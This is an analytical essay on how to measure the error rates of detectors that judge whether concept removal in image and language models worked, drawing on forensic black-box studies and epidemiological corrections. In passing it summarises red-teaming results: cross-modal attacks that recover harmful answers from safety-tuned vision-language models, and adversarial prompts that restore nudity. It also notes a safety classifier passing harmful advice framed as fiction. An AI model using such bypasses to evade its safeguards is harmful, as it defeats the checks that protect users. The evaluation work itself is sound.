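Inconclusives create a further problem, however they are counted. In the 2011 fingerprint study, individual examiners reached a conclusion on anywhere from 7% to 96% of different-source pairs. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) cites evidence that inconclusives are far more common in studies than in real cases. If so, examiners in real cases are reaching conclusions on the kinds of pairs they would call inconclusive in a study, and nobody has measured how often those conclusions are wrong.

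The same problem arises when a prompted vision-language model refuses to assess an explicit image or answers "unclear", because a researcher who drops those images may be dropping the hardest ones in the test.

### Closed sets

Many older firearms studies used a closed set, in which the correct source is always present. Researchers typically fired ten pistols, gave examiners samples from each, and asked them to assign about 15 questioned bullets or cartridge cases to the right guns. An examiner could get a perfect score by always choosing the closest match. That strategy doesn't work in a real case because the gun that fired the bullet may not be in the laboratory.

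Each answer in such a test also helps examiners work out the others. If an examiner decides that bullets A and B came from the same gun, bullet C must match both of them or neither. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared this to a Sudoku puzzle, where each number makes the next one easier to fill in. Participants can also work out that the set is closed without being told, and one team admitted that examiners could have guessed it from the answer sheet.

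PCAST compared four closed-set studies with the Ames study and a partly open study from Miami-Dade. In the Miami-Dade study, two of the 15 questioned samples came from a gun for which examiners had no reference samples.

| Design | Inconclusives | False positives among conclusive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (four studies) | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Partly open (Miami-Dade) | 41.8% | 2.1% |
| Open (Ames) | 33.7% | 1.5% |

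The council says that closed sets lowered the false positive rate more than 100-fold. That is right compared with the Miami-Dade study, but compared with the Ames study the reduction is a little under 80-fold. The rates also aren't quite comparable, because a false positive in a closed set means choosing the wrong gun when the right one is available, while in the other two designs it means choosing a gun when none is right. The studies used different guns and examiners too, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. Still, it is hard to explain why inconclusives nearly disappeared in closed sets except by the design. In 2014, a closed-set researcher acknowledged that leaving out some of the known sources would better reflect real casework.

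Validating a style classifier only on pictures in the 60 styles it was trained to recognize would be just as misleading, because an altered model may produce pictures that fit none of those styles.

### Volunteers and convenient samples

According to Khan and Carriquiry, every black-box study they knew of relied on examiners who volunteered, usually after an email to members of a professional association. People who volunteer for a test of their skill may well be better than average. Some researchers also restrict who can volunteer. The FBI/Ames study accepted only qualified, active examiners who belonged to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners and worked in accredited public U.S. laboratories.

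Khan and Carriquiry collected the résumés of 60 firearms experts from a legal database to see how well these rules fit people who testify. Of these experts, 63.3% were current members of the association and 65.0% worked for a public employer, but only 38.3% met both conditions, so these two rules alone would have excluded most of them. The database contains a disproportionate number of federal cases, so 38.3% is not a good estimate for the whole profession, but it casts doubt on the claim that the study represents examiners who testify in court.

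It is less clear how much the selection lowers the error rate. In a study of palm prints, examiners employed outside the United States made up 18% of active participants but made half of the false positives, which suggests that excluding them could lower the error rate substantially. But Ulery and colleagues found that certified fingerprint examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones without being significantly more accurate, and that years of experience made no clear difference.

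The researchers who used volunteers defend the choice on the ground that no list of all fingerprint examiners in the country exists, so nobody can draw a representative sample. Khan and Carriquiry agree that this is a serious obstacle. They suggest first inviting a random sample of association members, and later finding examiners through a random sample of court cases, which they have tried successfully in one state. A detector test would have a similar bias if it used only outputs that developers of removal methods offered to share, since developers are more likely to share outputs that make their method look good.

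The samples can be unrepresentative too. The Ames pistols were new and of a single model, and Cuellar and colleagues found no study that reported using damaged or corroded guns. They want researchers to first establish which guns and ammunition criminals use, and then sample from those. Similarly, a nudity detector tested on equal numbers of pornographic photographs and landscapes would score very well, but that score would be weak evidence of its accuracy on the half-dressed painted figures in a real removal test.

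### Missing answers and discarded errors

Many examiners who enroll in a study never finish it. Khan and Carriquiry worked out how much data was missing from several studies. The second column of figures covers only examiners who answered at least one question.

| Study | Enrolled examiners who answered nothing | Assigned comparisons left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (FBI, 2011) | 33.5% | 0.2% |
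| Cartridge cases (Ames, 2014) | 23.2% | 0.06% |
| Bullets (FBI/Ames) | At least 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Palm prints | 31.1% | 27.5% |
| Shoeprints | 33.0% | 9.6% |

The losses are even larger for some error rates. The palm-print study enrolled 328 examiners and assigned each of them 22 different-source pairs. Only 185 examiners gave a verdict on any of these pairs, and the false positive rate was calculated from their 2,560 verdicts, about 35% of the number planned.

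If answers were missing by chance, the estimated error rate would be less precise but not biased. Researchers usually attribute the missing answers to examiners being busy, but a busy examiner may do the easy comparisons first and never get to the hard ones, which would make the estimate too low.

The palm-print data offer some evidence of bias. Examiners employed abroad were 19% of the people Khan and Carriquiry analyzed but 29% of those who left more than half of their comparisons blank. Examiners from unaccredited laboratories, who also tended to be less accurate, were more likely to leave blanks as well. Two other groups with higher error rates were not more likely to do so. This evidence justifies further investigation but is weak, because the analysis tested four groups and the two positive results barely reach statistical significance.

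Khan and Carriquiry then simulated a study like FBI/Ames to see how much missing answers could distort the error rate. In one version, the simulated examiners skipped 87% of the comparisons that they would have got wrong. The remaining answers gave a false positive rate of 0.7%, the same as in the real study, but the rate for the full set was 3.6%. However, in the data that FBI/Ames later released, which was only part of the total, every false positive came from an examiner who had left nothing blank, which does not fit the simulation. The simulation therefore shows that the true rate can be much higher than a published rate of 0.7%, but it gives no reason to think the true rate in FBI/Ames was 3.6%.

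Better software can stop participants from picking out the easy comparisons. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that examiners in the 2025 fingerprint study could not skip a pair or change the order. About 9% of the assigned comparisons still went unanswered.

Researchers can also exclude errors after seeing them. In the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, 35 of the 42 false positives looked like clerical mistakes, although the researchers could not be certain. Excluding those 35 lowers the false positive rate from 4.2% to 0.7%. PCAST rejects such exclusions because a validation study must set its rules in advance, and because a clerical mistake in a real case could also implicate an innocent person. The equivalent in a detector test would be to drop malformed images as "invalid" after seeing the detector fail on them, even though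 a damaged model may produce many such images.

### Many verdicts from few guns

Researchers express the uncertainty in a measured error rate as a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For example, if a method makes no errors in 100 independent tests, PCAST calculates that its true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, point out that PCAST was wrong to treat the verdicts in black-box studies as independent. Each examiner judges many pairs, so a careless one can make many errors. Many examiners also judge the same pair, so one confusing pair can mislead several of them. A thousand verdicts may therefore contain much less information than a thousand independent tests.

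Hendricks and Neumann reanalyzed the 2011 fingerprint data with a method that allows for these connections. They repeatedly simulated the study with different error rates and kept the rates that produced results close to the real ones. Their estimates mostly agreed with the published rates, but the ranges around them were much wider. Ulery and colleagues had acknowledged the problem in an appendix but used the simpler calculation.

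The main weakness of firearms studies is the small number of guns they use. Cuellar and colleagues show that results can vary widely even between guns of the same model. In the FBI/Ames study, which used 27 Beretta pistols of the same type, examiners reached an elimination in 26% to 86% of different-source cartridge-case comparisons, depending on the pistol. The published confidence interval for the false positive rate, 0.55% to 1.57%, does not account for differences between guns. When Cuellar and colleagues included them, the interval extended to at least 18%.

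The study collected thousands of verdicts, but its cartridge cases came from only 37 guns. Those guns make only 18 pairs if each is used at most once, and even a perfect score on 18 independent tests would leave a true error rate of about 18% within the usual 95% interval. With so few guns, the study cannot rule out a high error rate unless we assume that other guns are much like these, though this doesn't mean that such a rate is likely. None of the 28 studies included an advance calculation of how many guns and examiners it needed.

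Detector tests are especially prone to this problem because images are so easy to generate. Images from the same prompt resemble one another, so a test with 10,000 images from 20 prompts may in effect repeat the same 20 cases.

### Examiners who know they are being tested

Participants know that someone will check their answers, so they may take more time than usual or be more reluctant to declare a match. Examiners in real cases may also learn information that influences them, such as a suspect's confession. For both reasons, the false positive rate in real cases could be higher than the measured rate.

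The false positive rate in real casework could also be lower than in these studies. Ulery and colleagues point out that their test left out the second examiner who checks an identification in a real laboratory, and the FBI/Ames study left out this check too. The evidence suggests that such checks would catch many false positives, provided the second examiner did not know the first one's verdict. No two examiners made the same false identification in either the 2011 or the 2025 fingerprint study. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners checked 15 of the 42 false positives and confirmed none.

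The Department of Justice went further and told PCAST that the chance of two examiners making the same error could be calculated by multiplying their error rates. The council disagreed, because a pair of prints that misleads one examiner is more likely to mislead another. The 2011 data support the council and suggest that a second check helps, but less than multiplication predicts. If examiners made false eliminations independently, at the overall rate of 5.3%, two of them would both wrongly eliminate the same pair about 0.28% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues put the figure at 0.85%.

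The best remedy for test awareness is to slip samples with known answers into examiners' ordinary work, which a few laboratories have tried on a small scale. Ulery and colleagues considered this ideal but perhaps unworkable in laboratories that handle physical evidence, where staff have to record everyone who touches an item. It would be simpler where all the work is electronic. With an automated detector, the risk comes from its developers, who might, for instance, tune the threshold to images they know will be in the test.

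## Measured error rates of removal detectors

The tests of removal detectors that come closest to a black-box study each have a serious weakness. The largest uses thousands of images, but most of its ground-truth labels come from prompts rather than people. Another uses human labels but includes very few forbidden outputs from altered models.

### Image detectors on photographs and generated images

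Liu and colleagues built the largest test set from three sources. The first was curated images similar to the detectors' training data, such as ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50 and NudeNet's own dataset for nudity. The second was LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. The third was images that Stable Diffusion generated from prompts written by ChatGPT. For each concept, half of the images were meant to contain it and half were meant not to. Each half of the generated set had 4,000 images for nudity and 1,000 for each of churches and parachutes.

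The table shows each detector's sensitivity on the three sources, and its false positive rate on generated images.

| Detector and concept | Sensitivity, curated images | Sensitivity, LAION | Sensitivity, generated | False positive rate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, nudity | 49.9% | 51.1% | 56.9% | 0.2% |
| Q16, nudity | 38.7% | 23.3% | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, church | 74.0% | 56.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
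| ResNet-50, parachute | 98.0% | 83.5% | 70.2% | 0.1% |

Liu and colleagues report accuracy and precision (the share of flagged images that really contain the concept) instead of false positive rates, but the false positive rates in the last column can be calculated from their figures because the test set has equal numbers of nude and non-nude images. NudeNet's precision on generated images was 99.6%, but it missed 43% of the nude images, and Q16 missed 94%.

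The results for Q16 and for parachutes support the common complaint that these detectors do badly on generated images because they learned from photographs. The results for churches and for NudeNet, which did slightly better on generated images, do not. Researchers would therefore have to check each detector and concept separately.

Q16 flagged generated images less readily than curated ones. Its false positive rate was about 17% on the curated images and under 1% on the generated ones, so a lower threshold might recover some of the nudity it missed. Some of the misses may also come from a difference in definitions, since a painterly nude beside a lake may not count as "inappropriate".

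### Whether the misses are real

Liu and colleagues seem to have labeled each generated image by its prompt. Images made from prompts containing "nude" went into the nude half, and images made from the same prompts without that word went into the clean half. They describe the dataset as manually selected but don't explain the selection. If Stable Diffusion sometimes ignored the word "nude", some of the images counted as NudeNet's misses were classified correctly. The cassette players in the 2023 removal test raised the same doubt.

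The church errors probably come from the detector. ResNet-50 missed 26% of the churches in ImageNet photographs, where the label didn't depend on a prompt, and 24% of the generated ones. It may be confusing churches with similar ImageNet categories, such as monasteries. The parachute result is harder to interpret. ResNet-50 recognized 98% of the parachutes in ImageNet photographs, which suggests that either the generated parachutes looked odd or some generated pictures had none, but there were only 50 parachutes in the photographs.

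Liu and colleagues also tested for nudity with CLIP, checking whether each picture was closer to "nude" or to "properly dressed". CLIP chose "nude" for 99.4% of the pictures in the nude half, but also for 44% of those in the clean half. That false positive rate makes it a poor detector, but the result still limits how many pictures in the nude half could have shown dressed people. If a tenth of them had, and those looked like the pictures in the clean half, CLIP would have called more than half of that tenth "properly dressed". Its sensitivity could then not have exceeded about 94%, well below the measured 99.4%. Few of NudeNet's misses were therefore plainly clothed people, though many could have been figures cropped at the shoulders or posed so that none of the six body parts that counted as nudity was visible.

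The most reliable figure comes from a smaller check, in which Liu and colleagues picked 300 generated images with easily recognizable nudity. NudeNet flagged 220 of them (73%), compared with 68% of a similar selection of curated images and 58% of one from LAION. The test was lenient, because an image counted as detected if NudeNet found even one of the six body parts. The result for generated images implies that NudeNet's false negative rate for obvious nudity in Stable Diffusion's pictures is about 27%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 32%. For all nude pictures from that model, the rate is probably between 27% and 43%. The lower figure comes from unusually easy images, and the upper one may include some pictures without nudity.

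The false positive rates are less reliable because the clean half of the test consisted mostly of images of ordinary clothed people, which are easy to classify correctly. NudeNet's low rate here therefore doesn't contradict the false alarms that other teams have reported. The test included few hard cases, such as the images produced when a removal method puts a nude figure into a swimsuit.

Liu and colleagues then trained a replacement detector, a version of CLIP with a separate classifier for each concept. On generated images, it detected nudity with 99.0% sensitivity and a 0.7% false positive rate. Its training data were 32,000 generated images with and without nudity, from the same model and the same kind of prompts as the test images. The result shows that a detector can learn to classify generated images, but if the labels came from the prompts, it may have partly learned to recognize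 the prompt.

All the generated test images came from the original model. The team also generated images from ten altered models but used them only to compare removal methods, so the resulting ranking relies on a detector whose error rate on altered models' images nobody had measured. NudeNet's 57% sensitivity wasn't measured on such images either, which matters when researchers apply NudeNet to an altered model.

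### Text detectors before and after removal

The main evidence on whether removal changes a detector's error rate comes from Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*. They fine-tuned three vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, to make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, using either text or images. They then tried to get the harmful answers back through the other type of input, for example by showing a text-trained model a picture of the written request.

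Two detectors scored the answers. The first was string matching, which counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of 28 refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I apologize". The second was Llama Guard 4, a version of Meta's safety classifier that can also process images.

Three university students from outside the research group supplied the ground-truth labels. Each labeled 250 answers, including 175 that all three saw. They didn't know which model, dataset or stage of the experiment an answer came from, or what the detectors had decided. They could label an answer safe, unsafe or borderline, or skip it. "Safe" covered refusals and gibberish, and "borderline" meant a refusal that leaked some of the harmful information.

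| Detector | Sensitivity | False negative rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 72% | 28% | About 16% | 69% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51% | 49% | 2.9% | 90% |

For the altered models alone, Llama Guard missed 74% of the harmful answers they still gave (its false negative rate).

String matching made other kinds of errors. One altered model answered a question about bombs by repeating that it didn't know but was sure the user could find out on the internet. String matching counted that answer as harmful because it contains none of the 28 refusal phrases. The list also includes single words such as "dangerous" and "illegal", so real instructions with a warning that used one of those words would count as a refusal.

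### How far to trust the 74%

All three students gave the same label to 111 (63%) of the 175 shared answers, two of the three agreed on 52, and all three differed on the other 12. Balaji and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. For the choice between safe and unsafe, the group's kappa was 0.77, which is good, but the values reported for each pair of students were only 0.54 or 0.55. The group and pair values can't describe the same choice, because a group kappa is roughly the average of the pair values. The vote counts suggest that the lower values include the borderline and skip labels. If so, the students mostly agreed once an answer was clearly safe or unsafe, but often disagreed about whether it was clear.

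The published counts are also inconsistent. The main table lists 93 unsafe answers, 15 of them from altered models, but an appendix gives a total of 83. The reported 74% also can't be a share of 15 answers, since the closest possible share is 11 of 15, or 73%. If 11 of 15 is the correct count, the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 89%.

The published percentages for both detectors are consistent with a set of 366 answers, 124 of them unsafe. That is close to the 400 different answers that the students labeled between them, so the rates probably cover nearly the whole set instead of the 175 shared answers. If so, there were more unsafe answers from altered models than the table lists, and the smallest totals that give a 74% miss rate are 19, 23 and 27. With 20 misses in 27, the interval would be 55% to 87%. Many answers in this larger set have a label from only one student, so the ground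 truth is less reliable.

The 49% is also the wrong figure to compare with the 74%, because it includes the altered models' answers. Llama Guard's false negative rate on the original models must have been below 49%. Assuming it missed 61 of 124 unsafe answers overall, its rate before removal was about 46% if 15 of the 124 came from altered models, or 42% if 27 did. Chance could just about explain the increase if the number was 15, but is unlikely to explain it if the number was 27.

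But removal may not be the only cause. The altered models faced extra attacks that rendered harmful requests as pictures of text, in styles ranging from recipes to foreign languages. If the students' sample included answers to those attacks, the prompts may also have made Llama Guard's task harder. A fairer comparison would give both models the same prompts and report the error rate for each prompt type. For now, the safest reading is that Llama Guard missed many harmful answers from the original models and probably missed more from the altered ones.

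### Why removal could change the errors

Removing a concept can lower a detector's sensitivity by changing the mix of violations that remain. Suppose a detector catches 90% of blatant violations and 30% of subtle ones. If the original model produces 80 blatant and 20 subtle violations, the detector catches 72 and 6 of them, for a sensitivity of 78%. If removal leaves 5 blatant and 15 subtle violations, the detector catches about nine of the 20, and its sensitivity falls to 45%, although it is no worse at judging either type. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect, because a test that works well on severe disease may miss mild cases.

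Balaji and colleagues attribute the 74% to subtle partial compliance, in which the altered model reveals some of the harmful information without answering outright. Elsewhere they suggest that Llama Guard mistakes repetitive, broken refusals for safe answers. That can't explain the misses, because the students also labeled broken answers safe.

Fiction can also hide a harmful answer. One altered LLaVA model gave advice on poisoning as part of a murder mystery. All three students rated it unsafe, but Llama Guard classified it as safe. Balaji and colleagues call such cases rare, but that is hard to reconcile with their own test, in which the detector missed half of the unsafe answers.

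Removal can also produce kinds of output that the detector never learned to judge, which could raise either error rate. A model that keeps repeating "I'm not sure I understand the question" gives string matching more chances for false positives, while a distorted body gives NudeNet more chances for false negatives. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows images from altered models that receive similar classifier scores even though people see different amounts of the concept in them. These examples don't give an error rate. The researchers therefore also measure changes inside the model, but they admit that their measures may favor methods like their own.

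### Prompted models as detectors

A prompted vision-language model can use finer categories than "present" and "absent". *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, to label each picture as safe, partial violation, full violation or not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means the picture contains no person.

The researchers compared Qwen's verdicts with those of 20 volunteers on pictures covering eight kinds of harm. Stable Diffusion generated the pictures, either unguarded or with one of two safeguards that steer it during generation. Of 400 pictures, the researchers kept the 328 that had at least three votes and used the majority label as ground truth. Qwen matched that label for 62% of them, or 83% after the researchers merged "safe" with "partial". On the merged scale, agreement ranged from 93% for sexual content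 to 70% for harassment, but each kind of harm had only about 40 pictures.

Qwen caught 32 of the 34 pictures that volunteers judged to be full violations, a false negative rate of about 6%. With so few pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Qwen also labeled 53 of the other 294 pictures, about 18%, as full violations. It therefore had few misses and many false alarms, the opposite of NudeNet and Llama Guard. Some of the false alarms may have occurred because the volunteers read a shortened version of the rules that Qwen received.

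The results combine all eight harms and all three generators, so they can't show whether Qwen misses more after a safeguard has acted or how well it detects full nudity.

In a larger check, Qwen judged which image was safer in each of 672 pairs from MJ-Bench, a benchmark for AI judges. When it chose one, it was right 94.7% of the time, but it declared a tie on more than half of the pairs. Counting ties as errors lowers its score to 41.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o made no errors when it chose, but it declared a tie on nearly two-thirds of the pairs. Like error rates that leave out forensic examiners' inconclusive verdicts, the higher score leaves out the ties. The test also provides little evidence about the error rate of yes-or-no verdicts, since a judge could rank two images correctly and still misclassify both.

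Whether EBSG outperforms a combination of two other safeguards, SAFREE and SGF, depends on whether Qwen or NudeNet scores the images. In the paper that introduced EBSG, both detectors scored the same images, generated from 79 adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts. NudeNet flagged 11.4% of EBSG's images and 1.3% of the combination's. Qwen classified 2.5% of EBSG's images and 7.6% of the combination's as full nudity.

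The definitions explain at least part of this reversal. Qwen's instructions list a topless person wearing bottoms as a partial violation, which the paper's headline safety score counts as a success. NudeNet, however, has a label for exposed female breasts.

### Outputs that fit neither verdict

Partial compliance is the hardest kind of text output to classify as forbidden or clean. Balaji and colleagues classed 12 of the 175 shared answers as borderline and describe them as refusals that leaked some harmful information. But they gave these answers that label by default, because all three students had disagreed on them. Another 11 answers that a student had called borderline became safe (eight) or unsafe (three) by majority vote. The borderline label therefore reflects disagreement among the students at least as much as leaked information.

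The team recalculated its results with borderline answers left out, then with them counted as safe, and then with them counted as unsafe. The share of harmful answers fell by about 36 percentage points after removal under all three rules, but the share that remained varied by 4.7 points depending on the rule. The choice of rule therefore has little effect on the claim that removal reduced harmful answers but a large effect on any claim that almost none are left.

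Gibberish can change the result much more. Balaji and colleagues put 72 text questions to LLaVA after removal training with images. String matching classified 40.3% of the answers as harmful, and Llama Guard classified 13.9% as harmful. They then tried their own removal method, CrossInf, which edits only the most influential parts of the model. The harmful share fell to 1.4% by Llama Guard's count but rose to 43.1% by string matching.

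They attribute the gap to LLaVA repeating the question or looping through confused replies, and their examples support this. But a detector that misses half of the unsafe answers can't confirm that only 1.4% were harmful. In the most extreme case, IDEFICS's harmful share under one CrossInf setting was 98.1% by string matching and 0.0% by Llama Guard. The answers could be almost all gibberish or include harmful ones that Llama Guard missed, and someone would have to read them to find out.

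Images raise a similar problem when removal destroys the picture or removes the person along with the nudity. Liu and colleagues used YOLO to look for people in images from models altered to remove nudity. YOLO found no one in up to 38.6% of the images from one method, Receler. EBSG shows that strong steering can turn a picture into noise, which NudeNet scores as safe.

Two methods from that team's Ring-A-Bell test show how much it matters how such pictures are treated. RECE edits the model's weights, while SAFREE steers generation. NudeNet flagged 8.9% of the images from each method. Qwen found no full nudity in RECE's images, but it found no person in 45.6% of them. In SAFREE's images, it found full nudity in 11.4% and no person in 5.1%. The success rates below count partial violations as successes, as the paper does.

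| Treatment of pictures without a person | RECE success rate | SAFREE success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 100% | 88.6% |
| Leave them out | 100% | 88.0% |
| Count them as failures | 54.4% | 83.5% |

A picture of an empty street is a success if the only question is whether nudity remains, but a failure for a user who asked for a portrait. Removing nudity and following the prompt need separate scores, because a single rate can hide either remaining nudity or a damaged model. Qwen seems reliable enough at identifying irrelevant pictures, since people agreed with all 79 of its "not relevant" verdicts in the human check. However, "not relevant" pictures are not always damaged. The team inspected EBSG's "not relevant" outputs from a follow-up test and found that all of them were coherent but had drifted from the prompt.

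Blurred images are harder to judge because a person may still recognize a blurred body as naked. *VisualErase* doesn't count heavily blurred bodies as nudity, which is defensible but lets a method improve its score by blurring nudity instead of removing it. A validation study would need to give its human labelers a rule for such images in advance and report the detector's errors on them separately.

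Language models can also replace a forgotten fact with an invented one. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* that many methods make the correct answer less likely without specifying what the model should say instead. A model that has supposedly forgotten a person may then make up a plausible name. A detector that searches for the real name passes this answer, as it should if the only question is whether the name leaked. But it also passes refusals, random guesses and meaningless text, so it can't distinguish a model that admits it doesn't know from one that is making things up or has broken down.

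## Base rates and the correction of a reported rate

The chance that a detector's flag is correct depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that actually contain the concept. Removal is supposed to lower the base rate, so a flag can be less likely to be correct on the altered model even if the error rates stay the same. Researchers who know the error rates can estimate the base rate from the share of outputs flagged.

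### Why a flag means less as the content grows rare

Liu and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 56.9% and a false positive rate of 0.24% for NudeNet on generated images. If NudeNet scored 100,000 images from a model that produces nudity half of the time, at those rates it would flag 28,450 of the 50,000 nude images and 120 of the 50,000 clean ones, so 99.6% of its flags would be correct.

Now suppose removal works well and the altered model produces nudity in one image per thousand. In a sample of 100,000 images, NudeNet flags 57 of the 100 nude images and 240 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 19% of its flags are correct, although the detector hasn't changed.

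Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula divides the number of correct flags by the total number of flags. This gives the detector's precision, which epidemiologists call the positive predictive value, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. The table applies the formula to 100,000 images using NudeNet's measured rates.

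| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28,450 | 120 | 99.6% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 5,690 | 216 | 96% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 569 | 238 | 71% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 57 | 240 | 19% | 0.30% |

A published precision of 99.6% therefore applies only to a test set in which half the images show nudity. The bottom row is also less certain than it looks, because a false positive rate of 0.24% is about ten images in 4,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12%, at which 32% of the flags would be correct, to 0.46%, at which 11% would be.

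False alarms also keep the apparent rate above zero, even when the true rate is zero. Between the top and bottom rows, the true rate falls 500-fold but the apparent rate falls only about 96-fold, so a very good removal method looks worse than it is. For most methods the apparent rate is too low, because missed cases of nudity outnumber false alarms whenever the base rate is above about 0.55%.

### NudeNet's flags in the VisualErase tests

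The tests of *VisualErase* are close to the extreme case in which the base rate is zero and every flag is false. NudeNet flagged the 36 of 118 cases mentioned earlier (30.5%) under UDA, an attack that searches for prompts to bring the nudity back. It also flagged 19.5% under TINA+, an attack that tries to recover the images without using text. Under the researchers' own decision rule, neither test produced recognizable explicit anatomy.

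How much we can learn about NudeNet from this depends on how good the rule is. The rule uses LlavaGuard's answers to two questions: whether explicit anatomy is visible, and whether the picture as a whole shows a nude. It counts an image as nude only if both answers are a clear enough "yes" and either the anatomy answer is especially confident or NudeNet's own score is at least 0.70.

The researchers checked the rule on 83 images, which they labeled without knowing which model had made them.

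| | Nudity present | Nudity absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule: "present"** | 15 | 0 |
| **Rule: "absent"** | 4 | 64 |

The sensitivity is 15 of 19, or 79%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 94%. The specificity is 64 of 64, with an interval of 94% to 100%. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the rule's thresholds on these same 83 images. One threshold, 1.640625, looks as if it came from a particular image's score. The set also excluded images without a definite label, which has the same effect as dropping inconclusive verdicts from a forensic study. This exclusion matters more than usual here, because this removal method often blurs anatomy instead of covering it.

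Even so, the rule probably missed few nude images among the 36 that NudeNet flagged under UDA. If four of them were nude and the rule missed each independently with a probability of 46%, the top of the interval, it would miss all four only about 4% of the time. So probably no more than three of the 36 flags were correct by the paper's definition, unless the rule's misses cluster on blurred bodies.

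NudeNet's false positive rate in these tests was about 20% to 30%, roughly a hundred times the 0.24% that follows from Liu and colleagues' results. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because VisualErase used a threshold of 0.45 and counted a case as flagged if either the ordinary output or an output from the attack triggered the detector. On ordinary prompts, NudeNet flagged only 1.7% of cases from the same altered model. Still, the 0.24% rate clearly doesn't apply to blurred figures and images produced by an attack.

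### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction that most of them still use, and it applies unchanged to detectors.

The apparent rate is the sum of correct flags and false flags:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

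Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the apparent rate minus the false positive rate. The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the rate at which the detector flags forbidden outputs minus the rate at which it flags clean ones. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses at random.

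In the earlier example of 200 images, the detector had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 95% and an apparent rate of 19%. The correction gives 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%, which is the true rate. The same correction, using NudeNet's measured error rates, raises the rates from Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 nudity counts from 17% to about 29% for the original model and from 3% to about 5% for the altered model. These last figures are only illustrations, since nobody measured NudeNet's errors on those images.

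The correction becomes unstable when J is small because it divides any error in the apparent rate by J. NudeNet's J on generated images is 0.57, so an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in the estimate. Q16's J is only 0.05, so the same error becomes 20 points. The formula fails when J is zero because, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out, a test that is equally likely to flag true cases and non-cases carries no information about how many true cases there are.

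The formula can also give a negative estimate of the true rate, for example when a detector with an assumed false positive rate of 0.24% flags 0.1% of outputs. Some researchers set such results to zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. Zero is a reasonable estimate, but a paper should also report the raw number, because a clearly negative one suggests that the assumed error rates are wrong.

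Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the apparent rate among n scored outputs, t is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, which were measured on m₁ forbidden and m₀ clean outputs labelled by people. Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. After successful removal t is close to zero, so the last term nearly vanishes and the precision of the estimate depends mostly on how precisely the specificity is known. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 human labels, Lee and colleagues found that 95% intervals built on the corrected rate contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals built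 on the uncorrected rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error balanced.

Uncertainty about the rule's sensitivity matters most for the original model. Under TINA+, the VisualErase rule detected nudity in 42% of the original model's cases. Correcting for a sensitivity of 79% raises that rate to 54%, but using the limits of the sensitivity interval gives corrected rates from 45% to 78%.

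Correcting a reported rate with error rates from somewhere else is more dangerous. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the method needs unbiased error rates for the application at hand. If someone corrected NudeNet's 30.5% from the UDA test with the rates from Liu and colleagues, the estimated nudity rate would rise to 53%. The VisualErase rule found no nudity, so here the correction would increase the error.

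### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer approach that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the apparent rate without using sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs under test, and researchers measure how far off the detector is on average in that sample. The researchers then shift the apparent rate for the remaining outputs by that amount.

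Suppose NudeNet flags 3.0% of 10,000 images from an altered model. People label another 500 random images from the same model and find nudity in 20 (4.0%), while NudeNet flags 14 of those 500 (2.8%). NudeNet's rate is 1.2 points too low in this sample, and adding that difference to 3.0% gives a PPI estimate of 4.2%.

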